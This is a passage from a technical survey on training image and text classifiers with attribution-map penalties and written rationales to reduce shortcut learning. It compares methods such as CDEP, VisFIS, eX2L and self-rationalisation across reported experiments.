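For a cow on grass with w = 2 and v = 0.2, p is 0.9 and this derivative is 2.56 + 1.15 = 3.71. The cross-entropy loss has a derivative of −0.1. With λ₁ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, one gradient step lowers the background weight from 2 to 1.64.

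The same step lowers the shape weight from 0.2 to 0.09, although nobody marked the shape. This happens because the penalty also falls when the model becomes less confident, and reducing any weight that supports "cow" makes it less confident. The side effect is proportional to w², so it fades as the background weight shrinks, and cross-entropy can then increase the shape weight. If λ₁ is far too large, the penalty outweighs cross-entropy and the model ends up guessing, as Ross and colleagues observed.

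They recommend increasing λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are about equal. Being off by a factor of ten made little difference in their test. This rule avoids a problem that invariant risk minimisation had in DomainBed, where choosing λ by validation accuracy favoured the shortcut.

### Experiments with decoys

The main image test, Decoy MNIST, adds a 4 × 4 grey square to a random corner of each handwritten digit. The shade of the square indicates the digit in training but is random at test. A small network reached 96% test accuracy on ordinary digits but 55% on the decoy version. When the squares were marked as irrelevant, it was as accurate on the decoy version as on ordinary digits.

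A second test attached four measurements of iris flowers to 100 breast cancer records, so that the species of flower matched the diagnosis. Average test accuracy was 92% with the flower measurements and 81% without them. After training with the penalty, accuracy was almost the same with or without the flower measurements.

The most informative test used 5 × 5 coloured images that could be classified perfectly by either of two rules: whether the four corners had the same colour, or whether the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. Without a penalty, networks always learned the corner rule. Penalising the corners made them learn the other rule, and they used both rules across a wide range of intermediate penalty settings. The switch required masks for about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, but only 50 if every training batch included some of the masked images.

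When no masks exist, Ross and colleagues propose generating a series of models for an expert to compare:

1. Train a model without a penalty.
2. For each example, mark the features whose gradient is at least a fraction c of the largest one. They often used c = 0.67.
3. Train a new model with those features penalised.
4. Add its most influential features to the mask and repeat, until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing.

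On the coloured images, the second model learned the second rule and the third did no better than chance, as expected with only two rules. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition restored the ordinary accuracy, but in some cases the last models used the squares again. The procedure doesn't identify which model is right, so an expert has to choose. It also works only if at least one of the models the expert inspects uses the intended feature.

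### Contextual decomposition

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, replaced the gradient with *contextual decomposition*. This method passes a chosen group of features S and everything else through the network side by side, and splits the result of each layer into two parts. At the end, the class scores are g(x) = β(x) + γ(x), where β is the contribution of the group and γ is the rest. Their penalty, CDEP, compares β (after converting it to probabilities) with a target that the user provides:

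$$\text{cross-entropy}+\lambda\sum_i\sum_S\big\|\beta(x_{i,S})-\mathrm{expl}_{x_{i,S}}\big\|_1.$$

The target is zero for a region that should not matter. Because S can be any group, the user can also penalise single pixels while leaving combinations of pixels alone. Rieger and colleagues did this with coloured digits, because a single pixel can show a digit's colour but not its shape. They call the targets ground truth. A later overview, *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (2021), uses the term "prior knowledge", which fits better because the user can choose a wrong target and so train a wrong model.

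Their main experiment used 21,654 photographs of skin lesions, 2,282 of them malignant. About half the benign images show a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant ones do. A program made the masks by dividing each image into segments and marking those whose colour differed strongly from "typical caucasian skin tone", a rule that could go wrong on darker skin. The table gives AUROC and the F1 score, which combines the share of malignant lesions the model finds with the share of its malignant predictions that are correct.

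| Training | AUROC, images without patches | F1, images without patches | AUROC, all images | F1, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary, patched images removed | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

CDEP did best, but removing the patched images from training achieved about half the gain. The test is also indirect because it includes no malignant lesions with patches, where the shortcut would be dangerous. Even the model that never saw a patch in training did better on the full set than on images without patches, so the patched images may be easier for other reasons. The gradient penalty's low scores are weak evidence against it, because memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to use small batches and a low learning rate with it, and they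 could not tune it widely.

### Letting a user correct explanations

Masks can also come from a dialogue with the model, an approach called *explanatory interactive learning*. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, describe it as a loop of four steps:

1. *Select* an example.
2. *Explain* the model's prediction with an attribution map.
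3. *Obtain* a correction from the user, who may accept the answer but reject the reason.
4. *Revise* the model.

They compared six methods on decoy digits, decoy clothing pictures, and skin lesions. Four of the methods penalise wrong reasons: the original gradient penalty, versions based on Grad-CAM and on influence functions (which use second derivatives), and CDEP. HINT instead rewards the model for attending to the right region. The counterexample method adds copies of the image with the marked region changed but the label kept the same. The last column shows the change in accuracy when the masks were arbitrary.

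| Method | Decoy digits | Decoy clothing | Skin lesions | Decoy digits, arbitrary masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% | n/a |
| Gradient penalty | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% | +3.3 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% | −4.2 |
| Influence-function penalty | 99.1% | 87.6% | 80.3% | −22.1 |
| CDEP | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% | +17.8 |
| HINT | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% | +4.1 |
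| Counterexamples | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% | +0.3 |

Without decoys, ordinary training scored 98.8% on the digits and 89.1% on the clothing, so the gradient penalty recovered essentially all the accuracy lost to the decoys. HINT did not improve accuracy on the clothing, which may be because a model can attend to the right region and still use the decoy.

The result for CDEP is troubling because arbitrary masks improved its accuracy on the digits by 17.8 points, almost as much as the 18.2 points from correct masks. Most of its gain there therefore can't have come from what the user marked. A similar control would be worth running on the skin-lesion images that Rieger and colleagues used.

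The gradient penalty worked almost as well with incomplete masks as with full ones, but the counterexample method's gain on the digits fell from 20.0 points to 6.7. Images added using incomplete masks still contained part of the decoy. The gradient penalty also needed only a few dozen corrections, far fewer than the counterexample method.

No method improved accuracy on skin lesions, although most of the attribution maps showed less activity on the patches. The reduction was largest in the kind of map that training had penalised. The Grad-CAM penalty reduced the share of activity on the patch from 35.2% to 0.9% in Grad-CAM maps, but only from 63.6% to 34.7% in maps from LIME, which tests the model on altered copies of the image. The next section covers VisFIS and other tests of whether cleaner maps go with changed behaviour.

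Correcting one shortcut can also expose another. After the penalty discouraged the model from using the patches, the maps highlighted dark corners in some of the photographs, a cue Friedrich and colleagues had not known about. A user would then have to repeat the correction process for the new cue.

### eX2L: separating two classifiers' explanations

If the data record the value of the spurious feature, a second classifier can locate it. Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, train one network to predict the label y and another to predict the nuisance attribute c, such as the background. They then penalise the similarity S between the two Grad-CAM maps:

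$$\mathcal L(x,y;\theta)+\lambda_c\,\mathcal L(x,c;\phi)+\lambda_{\text{sim}}\,S\big(L^y,L^c\big).$$

If both maps highlight the grass, the penalty is high, and the label network can lower it by using the animal. The method doesn't require anyone to draw masks, and it avoids second derivatives by treating the Grad-CAM weights α as constants. However, training two networks takes about twice as long.

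The worst-group accuracies below are for the version that measures similarity by the mean absolute difference between the maps. Spawrious is a dataset of AI-generated dog pictures in which the pairing of breed and background changes between training and testing.

| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | eX2L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 25.1% | 63.8% | 67.6% |
| Waterbirds | 23.7% | 86.0% | 87.5% |
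| CelebA | 39.6% | 84.1% | 82.6% |
| Spawrious, easy | 84.1% | 90.3% | 88.1% |
| Spawrious, hard | 54.9% | 54.4% | 66.3% |

Much of eX2L's improvement over ERM probably comes from balanced sampling. eX2L draws every group equally often, while the ERM baseline does not. When eX2L used ordinary sampling instead, its worst-group accuracy on validation data fell from 66.4% to 5.4% on the digits and from 85.7% to 53.4% on Waterbirds. Medina and colleagues don't report results for ERM with balanced groups, but Sagawa and colleagues found that it reached 88.0% on Waterbirds.

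Balancing can't easily explain the result on the hard version of Spawrious, because group DRO used it too. But eX2L's accuracy on that version had a standard deviation of 8.7 points over three runs, and other measures of similarity gave average accuracies from 38.0% to 64.3%. With a stronger network, eX2L's lead over group DRO shrank from 11.9 points to 2.8.

The objective can also be met without removing the shortcut. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the overlap between their maps, so the nuisance classifier's map could shift to the sky while the label classifier goes on using the grass.

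### Counterfactual augmentation guided by attribution

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, use attribution to alter the training images instead of penalising the maps. Their example is a swan, which a model should recognise from its head, neck or wings even when one of them is hidden. The method, SS-CA, works as follows:

1. Pick a class that the model finds nearly as likely as the true one.
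2. Divide the image into regions and select, one at a time, those whose removal does most to move the prediction towards that class.
3. Keep the selection only if weakening these regions makes the true class less certain without changing the answer.
4. Replace the regions with a mixture of blurred, low-detail and average colour.
5. Train on the altered image with its original label, alongside the original image.

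With a frozen CLIP image encoder, accuracy rose from 71.4% to 77.1% on ImageNet and from 31.6% to 49.7% on artistic renditions of the same kinds of object. Gains were much smaller with ResNet-101, a convolutional network whose layers were all trained. Its accuracy rose from 36.8% to 38.4% on renditions and hardly changed on ordinary images.

The choice of regions accounts for only part of the gain. On renditions, selecting regions this way brought CLIP to 34.8%, and the mixed filling added the other 14.9 points. The main ablation doesn't apply the same filling to random regions, so it's unclear how much the attribution matters. Chen and colleagues also ran the baselines with SS-CA's training settings instead of tuning each one separately.

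SS-CA needs no human input, so it has no information about which evidence is spurious. If the model recognises a swan by the water, the method reduces its reliance on the water, as intended. But if the model already uses the bird, the method reduces its reliance on the bird and may teach it to use the water instead. None of the experiments reverses a known cue, so they measure general robustness rather than reliance on a shortcut.

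### The cost of masks and second derivatives

A few dozen masks were enough for decoy squares, which look alike and sit in corners. Natural cues vary more and will probably need more masks. A program can mark cues that a simple rule can identify, such as coloured patches or words that indicate gender. Otherwise an expert has to look at each image, which Rieger and colleagues warn can be very expensive in medicine.

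Gradient penalties also increase the computation and memory needed for training. The penalty contains a derivative with respect to the input, and the update differentiates it again with respect to the weights, as in the logistic example. Every part of the network must therefore be twice differentiable. Rieger and colleagues estimate that even the simplest gradient penalty more than doubles the memory needed. CDEP computes its scores during the forward pass, so it needs only a little extra memory and works with frozen early layers. SS-CA took 1.54 times as long as ordinary training and used 1.37 times as much memory.

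### Cues without a location

A mask marks a region of an image, so it cannot isolate a cue that is spread across the whole image. The compression traces that Stojnić and colleagues studied affect nearly every pixel, as does a camera's colour cast. Marking every pixel would penalise the model for all sensitivity to the input, including sensitivity to the intended feature.

The same difficulty arises when the cue and the intended feature occupy the same pixels, as a digit's colour and shape do. In CelebA, hair is the feature to classify but also indicates gender. Medina and colleagues found that a strict pixel-by-pixel comparison of maps did worse there than a more tolerant one, which matched group DRO's worst-group accuracy of 84.1%.

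Penalising the contributions of single pixels, as CDEP does, can separate colour from shape because shape depends on how pixels combine. It wouldn't help separate hair colour from gender, since a network also has to combine many pixels to recognise a person's gender.

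## Whether better attribution maps mean less shortcut use

Suppose that training with masks moves an attribution map from the grass to the cow. It is tempting to conclude that the model now recognises cows by their shape. That follows only if the map describes the model correctly and nothing outside the marked region still affects the answer. Researchers have tested the inference by measuring four things separately:

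- *Plausibility* is agreement between the map and a human rationale, for instance the share of the attribution that falls on the cow.
- *Faithfulness* is agreement between the map and what actually determined the output. A common test removes the highest-scoring pixels and checks whether the answer changes sooner than it does when the lowest-scoring pixels go first.
- *Accuracy under shift* is accuracy on data where the cue no longer matches the label.
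- *Reliance* on the cue is how much the answer depends on the cue itself, measured by changing only the cue or by showing the model nothing else.

Plausibility can reach its maximum while reliance stays exactly the same. Take again the network that scores a picture as 3b + 2s, where the background b and the shape s are each +1 for "cow" and −1 for "camel". Its input gradient is 3 for the background and 2 for the shape, so 40% of the attribution falls on the shape. Now replace the background term with a steep step:

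$$3\tanh(10b)+2s.$$

At b = 1 and b = −1 the step's gradient is below one millionth, so almost all the attribution falls on the shape. But tanh(10) is almost exactly 1, so every picture gets the same score as before, and the network still labels a cow on sand a camel. Larger changes to the input reveal that the network still relies more on b, since setting b to zero moves the score by 3 and setting s to zero moves it by only 2.

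### Text classifiers that change only the supervised map

Real networks can do something similar. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) trained a language model to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They penalised the model when the words that got the most attention in its last layer differed from the words in human rationales. They then checked other attribution maps that the penalty had not targeted.

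The table gives the AUROC for telling marked words from unmarked ones by their attribution scores. ALTI and DecompX trace each word's influence through all the layers. In the last column, training forced a map of the combined attention from every layer to match the rationales closely.

| Attribution map | Ordinary training | Last-layer attention penalised | All-layer attention forced to match |
|---|---|---|---|
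| Last-layer attention | 35.6% | 78.6% | 63.2% |
| Input times gradient | 50.7% | 50.6% | 67.6% |
| ALTI | 59.0% | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| DecompX | 58.5% | 58.4% | 76.9% |

The usual penalty greatly changed the supervised map but left the others almost unchanged. By the last layer, the network has already mixed information from different words, so it can attend to the marked words there and still use the rest. The F1 score still rose on four other collections of reviews, by 2.1 points on one and less than a point on the others. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that these gains don't seem to come from greater reliance on the marked words.

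Forcing the all-layer map to match the marked words also changed every other map, but F1 fell by 1.5 to 2.5 points on all four collections, possibly because the marked words leave out context that the classifier needs.

### Chest X-rays with better accuracy and worse maps

Earlier, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) had questioned whether better attribution maps mean less shortcut use, in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. They built two chest X-ray tasks, each with a known confounder. In the first, the network had to detect an enlarged heart, and 90% of the sick patients in training came from one of two collections. In the second, it had to detect pneumonia, and 90% of the positive training images were taken from the same direction. The test sets reversed both correlations.

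The masks covered the edges of the heart images and everything outside an expert's boxes on the pneumonia images. Besides the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, the team tried several other ways to use the masks. GradMask penalises the gradient of the difference between the two class scores. ActDiff instead compares the network's internal features o for the full image and for a copy with the pixels outside the region shuffled:

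$$\text{cross-entropy}+\lambda\,\|o(x_{\text{masked}})-o(x)\|_2.$$

An adversarial version trains a second network to tell the two kinds of features apart. The simplest control trains only on the shuffled copies. The table gives AUROC on the reversed test and the overlap between the network's map and the expert's region, as a fraction of the total area they cover together.

| Training | Heart: AUROC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUROC | Pneumonia: overlap |
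|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Shuffled copies only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |

On pneumonia, ActDiff had the best AUROC and the least overlap. Across all the runs on X-rays, Viviano and colleagues found no positive correlation between AUROC and overlap. They did find one on a synthetic task where the network had to count crosses and a small box in a corner indicated the answer.

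The difference probably arises because the box has a location, whereas the viewing direction of an X-ray changes the whole image, including the part inside the expert's boxes. GradMask's result on pneumonia also shows why accuracy under shift is an imperfect measure of reliance. An AUROC of 0.49 is no better than guessing, but a network that followed the cue would score far lower. GradMask therefore seems to have reduced reliance on the viewing direction without teaching the network to recognise pneumonia. The datasets were small and the shifts large, so the lack of correlation may not hold for milder shifts.

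Attribution maps can be useful evidence even if they aren't expected to match a human-drawn mask. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) rank image regions by average attribution in three models: the suspected model, one trained on balanced data, and one trained to predict the sensitive attribute, such as sex. If the suspected model's ranking resembles the attribute model's, it may be using the same cue. In their experiments, the correlations between rankings changed with the strength of the association between attribute and label in the training data. This evidence is correlational, but it doesn't require a person to see the cue.

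### Random maps in visual question answering

In visual question answering, a model answers a written question about a picture. It can often do so without using the picture, by giving the usual answer to that kind of question. The VQA-CP dataset penalises this shortcut by making different answers common in training and testing. The methods HINT and SCR improved accuracy on VQA-CP by 8 to 10 points by training models to be more sensitive to the regions that people considered relevant.

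Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with useless maps. One set marked the irrelevant regions as important, another assigned importance at random, and a third redrew the random values on every pass through the data.

| Regions that training emphasised | HINT, test accuracy | SCR, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary model) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
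| Relevant, according to people | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, changing | 48.1% | 49.2% |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between models trained with useful maps and those trained with useless ones. The models also got the same questions right or wrong in about 90% of cases. All of them had lower accuracy on the training data, which fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%. Shrestha and colleagues argue that the extra loss made the models less likely to default to the usual answers. To test this, they dropped the maps and added a term that pushes the scores of all answers, right or wrong, towards zero. Applying this term to a fixed 1% of the training data gave a test accuracy of 48.9%.

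Compared with useless maps, human maps made the explanations somewhat more plausible but did not improve accuracy under shift. Shrestha and colleagues counted how often a correct answer depended most on a region outside the three most relevant ones. With human maps, this happened for 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's. The rates were higher with useless maps.

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, object that such tests assume the model receives the relevant visual information. These models work from a list of detected objects that is often wrong or incomplete, so a map can point to an object that the input doesn't properly describe. Reich and Schultz report that visual grounding methods can be much more effective once the evaluation corrects for this.

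### The VisFIS reply

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, accepted the random-map test as a standard and designed a method to pass it. Let e be the human rationale, x_e the picture with only the important regions left, x_u the picture with only the unimportant ones, and ẽ the model's own map. VisFIS adds four terms to the usual loss:

$$\lambda_1\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x_e),y\big)+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(U,f(x_u)\big)+\lambda_3\|\tilde e_u\|_1+\lambda_4\big(1-\cos(e,\tilde e)\big).$$

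The first term, *sufficiency*, uses the cross-entropy CE to reward the right answer when the input shows only the important regions. *Uncertainty* pushes the prediction towards the uniform distribution U when the input shows only unimportant regions. *Invariance* penalises attribution to those unimportant regions in the model's map, and *alignment* rewards similarity between that map and the human one.

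The main test used questions about computer-generated scenes, and the mix of answers differed between training and testing. Plausibility is the rank correlation between the two maps, multiplied by 100.

| Added terms | Accuracy under shift | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 28.8 |
| Sufficiency | 40.9% | 16.3 |
| Uncertainty | 38.3% | 8.6 |
| Invariance | 38.9% | 28.6 |
| Alignment | 41.6% | 37.2 |
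| All four (VisFIS) | 43.8% | 22.7 |

With random rationales, VisFIS scored 33.3%, below the ordinary model. It also fell below the ordinary model on two datasets of photographs, so its gains depend on what people marked. On the first dataset, HINT scored 38.0% and SCR 37.3%, both below the 39.1% from hiding random regions without human input. This agrees with the negative result of Shrestha and colleagues.

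However, the most accurate model had less plausible maps than the ordinary one. Ying and colleagues explain this by separating faithful maps from unfaithful ones across about 4 million predictions. When maps were highly faithful, predictions were correct about 90% of the time if the map was fully plausible and about 12.5% of the time if it was completely implausible. Plausibility had essentially no relationship with accuracy when maps were unfaithful.

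We would expect this pattern if models answer correctly when they use the right regions. But as Ying and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't establish that improving a map improves the answer. Easy questions, for example, could produce both a correct answer and a sensible map. Ying and colleagues also tested whether measures of sufficiency, uncertainty and invariance help predict which models stay accurate under the shift. Ordinary accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.863 with accuracy under shift, and adding those measures didn't raise it (0.852).

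### A test with three known shortcuts

None of these experiments on visual questions measured reliance on a cue that the researchers could isolate. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, built a dataset for that purpose. They placed items of clothing from Fashion-MNIST on photographs from CIFAR-10, and asked networks to name the item. The shortcut was one of three cues:

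- a coloured square in the upper-left corner
- the kind of object in the background photograph
- a colour cast over the whole image

In training, the cue matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of images. In the shifted test, it matched 10% of the time, which is chance with ten classes. A model that used only the strongest cue would therefore score 95% on images like those in training and 10% on shifted ones. The networks were a ResNet18 trained from scratch and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The team applied the four VisFIS terms separately and together, using the outline of the clothing as the rationale.

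The main results for ResNet18 differed depending on whether the objective changed the input or constrained the attribution map. Sufficiency raised average accuracy on the shifted test by up to 4.8 points. Invariance and alignment raised the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. The uncertainty objective rarely helped.

Dembinsky and colleagues measured reliance directly by subtracting each network's accuracy on images that contained only the cue from its accuracy on images that contained only the clothing. Sufficiency shifted this difference towards the clothing most consistently, mainly for the square and for strongly correlated backgrounds, where it also improved accuracy most. The changes under invariance and alignment were smaller and less regular.

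The improvement in the maps' plausibility also depended partly on the explanation method. The training objective supervised input gradients, and the improvement carried over to two related gradient methods. It was weaker in maps made by hiding parts of the image, much as Friedrich and colleagues found with skin lesions.

The benefits of the four terms did not add up when the terms were combined. The combination helped with some of the squares but often caused a larger drop in accuracy on familiar images. That drop isn't necessarily a fault, because the shortcut improves accuracy on those images. The team reused the weights chosen for each term alone, so better tuning might improve the combination. The vision transformer had less room for improvement and showed the same overall pattern.

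### Why changing the input worked better

The shortcut is useless on an image that contains only the clothing. Suppose the square indicates the correct class 95% of the time and a network relies on it entirely. If the network's confidence is well calibrated, its cross-entropy on full images is about 0.31, so ordinary training does little to change it. On images of the clothing alone, it can only guess among ten classes, and its cross-entropy is at least 2.30. Even with a weight of 0.25, the clothing-only term makes up about two thirds of the total loss, and the network can reduce it only by learning to recognise clothing.

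Requiring sufficiency doesn't stop the network from using the shortcut, though, because the full images stay in the training set and the square still predicts their labels. The network can learn to recognise the clothing and still use the square whenever it is present, which may be why the gains were moderate.

A penalty on the map gives the network more ways to lower the penalty without relying less on the shortcut. The invariance term in this experiment divides the map by its total, so it depends on the share of attribution outside the clothing. If the gradients add up to 2 on the square and 2 on the clothing, that share is 50%. Raising the clothing total to 18 lowers the share to 10%, although the network is as sensitive to the square as before. The extra sensitivity might be to fine details of the fabric that rarely affect the answer.

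Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, give a more general reason. A gradient penalty controls the model only in the immediate neighbourhood of each training example, as with the steep step at the start of this section. For a simplified class of models, they prove that the output can still change substantially when the irrelevant feature moves further, unless the whole function is very smooth. Forcing the model to be that smooth can make it less accurate. Their alternative searches for the change ε within the masked pixels m that hurts the model most, and trains on the result:

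$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\alpha\max_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty\le\kappa}\ell\big(f(x+\epsilon\odot m),y\big).$$

The table gives worst-group accuracy. Each decoy image has a digit in one half and a simple pattern in the other. The pattern reveals the label in training but not at test. The leaf images test whether a network can recognise a plant disease after the background becomes uniform.

| Training | Decoy digits | Plant leaves | Skin lesions |
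|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Worst-case changes | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Both | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |

Changing the input did better than the gradient penalty on all three datasets, but combining the two did far better on the decoys. Half of each decoy image is irrelevant, and no search can cover every way of altering so many pixels. Heo and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a linear model. It is trained with random noise added to D irrelevant features, each of which equals the label. The intended feature has noise of variance 1/K and gets the weight K/(K + D). With K = 10, that weight falls from 0.5 with 10 irrelevant features to 0.1 with 90. A map penalty can therefore reduce reliance on a cue, particularly when combined with a method that changes the cue itself.

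Neither approach worked well on colour casts because, like compression traces, they have no specific location that a mask could isolate. The cut-out clothing keeps its tint, and a map that falls entirely on the clothing doesn't show whether the network uses the shape or the tint. The map penalties came closer to matching sufficiency on this cue, but mostly because sufficiency helped less.

### Why faithfulness sometimes fell

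Dembinsky and colleagues also tested whether the maps identified the pixels that mattered to the network. They removed pixels step by step, starting with either the highest or the lowest scores, and recorded whether the network kept its original answer. Let L_k be 1 if the answer survives k steps of removing the lowest scores first, and M_k be 1 if it survives k steps of removing the highest first (both are 0 otherwise). With n steps in all, the measure is

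$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}w_k\,(L_k-M_k),\qquad w_k=\Big(1-\frac{k-1}{n}\Big)^3.$$

Early steps dominate. With 20 steps, the first has a weight of 1 and the tenth a weight of 0.17.

A network that relies on the coloured square can do very well on this test, because its map highlights the square and removing the square changes the answer at once. The map is then faithful even though the network is using a shortcut. Training with all four terms on the strongest square made the network more accurate under shift and less reliant on the square, and it made the maps more plausible, but faithfulness fell for every explanation method. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the maps had moved further towards the clothing than the network's behaviour had, and so understated how much the network still depended on the square.

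Faithfulness also fell in all six kinds of map when sufficiency improved accuracy and reduced reliance on the strongest background cue. This fall may be more harmless, because a network that recognises a shirt from many parts can still give the right answer after losing the most important pixels, which lowers the faithfulness score.

The accuracy gains in this experiment are probably overstated. For each term and dataset, the main results use the penalty weight with the highest accuracy on the shifted test itself, although an appendix describes tuning on validation data. Picking the best of five weights on the test images favours the new methods over the ordinary model, which has no weight to choose. The same selection produced no noteworthy gain on the dataset without a shortcut, so chance alone may not have added much. All three cues were also artificial, and natural ones may be harder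 to separate from the object.

### Rationales grounded in physics

Dembinsky and colleagues argue that map penalties can still work when the rationale has a causal basis, and cite an example from materials testing. In *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2025) trained networks to find the tip of a crack from measurements of how a metal surface deforms. An ordinary network concentrated on the path of the crack, where the measurements often contain errors. Fracture mechanics provides a formula for the stress around the tip, so the team could calculate a target map for each sample without anyone drawing it.

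Ten networks were trained with each of four target maps, and another ten without one. One physical target marked all areas of high stress equally, and the other marked areas more weakly as the stress decreased. Two misleading targets marked corners of the image. In the table, "reliability" is the share of samples from a different experiment in which the network marked exactly one connected area. The faithfulness test removes the highest-scoring areas first, so lower values are better.

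| Target map | Validation loss | Reliability under shift | Faithfulness test, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress, yes or no | 0.67 | 94% | 0.51 → 0.36 |
| Stress, gradual | 0.67 | 67% | 0.47 → 0.31 |
| One corner | 0.70 | 78% | 0.47 → 0.59 |
| Two corners, gradual | 0.72 | 85% | 0.52 → 0.55 |
| None | 0.72 | 86% | 0.60 → 0.60 |

Unlike the random maps in visual question answering, the misleading targets led to worse performance on the original task than the physical ones and made the maps less faithful. The stress field contains information about where the tip is, so a network that attends to it can do the task. An outline of a cow or a shirt shows only where the object is, so the network can still use the object's colour.

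The evidence on distribution shift is more mixed. The gradual target came from the same physics but was 19 points less reliable than ordinary training. A single area in the wrong place also passes the measure, because the shifted data had no labels. Talies and colleagues kept the version of each network with the lowest validation loss, so the losses show peak performance. They didn't test reliance on the crack path directly by altering it to see whether the predictions changed.

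## Training on written explanations and chains of thought

Written rationales can describe cues that have no location to mask. For example, an annotator can write that the tint of a picture doesn't matter. Rationales can also describe relations between parts of an input. The simplest way to train on them is to have the model write the explanation itself.

### Explanations as training targets

A *self-rationalising* model outputs a label together with an explanation in ordinary language. If x is the input, y the label and e the human explanation, training minimises

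$$-\log p(y\mid x)\;-\;\lambda\log p(e\mid x,y).$$

With λ = 1, this is the usual language-model loss on the label followed by the explanation. For example, a model might read that a couple are playing in the tide with their son, and then that the family is sitting down for dinner. It should output "contradiction" and explain that the family can't do both at once.

This loss doesn't require the label to depend on the reasons. The model outputs the label first, so the explanation can't affect it at test time. Training on explanations can therefore help only by changing the weights that both outputs share. In SNLI, a standard dataset of such sentence pairs, the word "sleeping" strongly predicts "contradiction". A model could choose its label from that word alone and then write a convincing explanation, just as an image model can produce a plausible attribution map without changing its behaviour.

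Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on six language models with 140 to 774 million parameters. They trained over 700 models, with and without explanations, on 1,000 to 100,000 sentence pairs and on up to 7,598 common-sense questions. They trained the self-rationalising models on each example twice, once with the label alone and once with the explanation added, because training only on the version with explanations worked less well.

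One of their tests uses sentence pairs that people edited to change the correct label. Another uses a "hard" subset of the ordinary test data, in which words such as "sleeping" point to the wrong label. The table gives accuracy for BART-large, one of the bigger models, after training on 1,000 sentence pairs. The last column gives the difference in accuracy between the hard subset and an "easy" one, where such words point to the right label.

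| Training | Ordinary test | Edited pairs | Hard subset | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 84.6% | 71.2% | 73.8% | 14.7 |
| Labels and explanations | 85.7% | 73.0% | 75.9% | 12.7 |
| Labels and shuffled explanations | 84.0% | 69.1% | 71.3% | 18.9 |

Training with shuffled explanations, each written for a different example, made the model less accurate than training on labels alone. The content of the explanations therefore matters here, whereas the content of the maps did not in Shrestha and colleagues' visual question answering experiments. But the gains are small, and the last column is noisy because the easy subset has only 76 examples.

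With more training data, the explanations often made performance worse. Every model except BART-large did worse on the hard subsets of the sentence-pair test than the same model trained on labels alone. The T5 models did worse at every data size on HANS, which tests for shortcuts based on sentence structure. Within a family, larger models generally improved more or declined less. Ross and colleagues don't identify the cause of the reversal.

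The effect also depended on the kind of explanation. On the common-sense questions, BART-large scored 49.0% on the hard subset without explanations. Explanations of why the right answer was right raised this by 2.2 points, while explanations of why the other answers were wrong lowered it by 3.7. Cutting the second kind to the same maximum length as the first didn't remove the harm, possibly because explanations of wrong answers mostly discuss things unrelated to the right one.

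### Selecting the evidence before answering

Another design makes the prediction depend on the explanation. One network selects a few words or sentences from the input, and a second network predicts the label from that selection alone. If human rationales are available, training adds a cross-entropy term that rewards the first network for selecting what people marked.

Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, tested such models by inserting a misleading sentence at test time. For the claim that Jennifer Lopez was married, for example, they inserted a sentence saying that Jason Bourne was unmarried. The table gives scores before and after the insertion for one selection method and for a BERT model that reads the whole text. FEVER is a fact-checking dataset, and MultiRC and SQuAD contain questions about a passage. Scores are F1 on SQuAD and accuracy on the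 other two.

| Model | FEVER | MultiRC | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything | 90.7% → 77.9% | 70.7% → 63.0% | 87.2% → 59.1% |
| Reads everything, human rationales | 91.9% → 77.1% | 71.5% → 64.0% | 87.0% → 57.3% |
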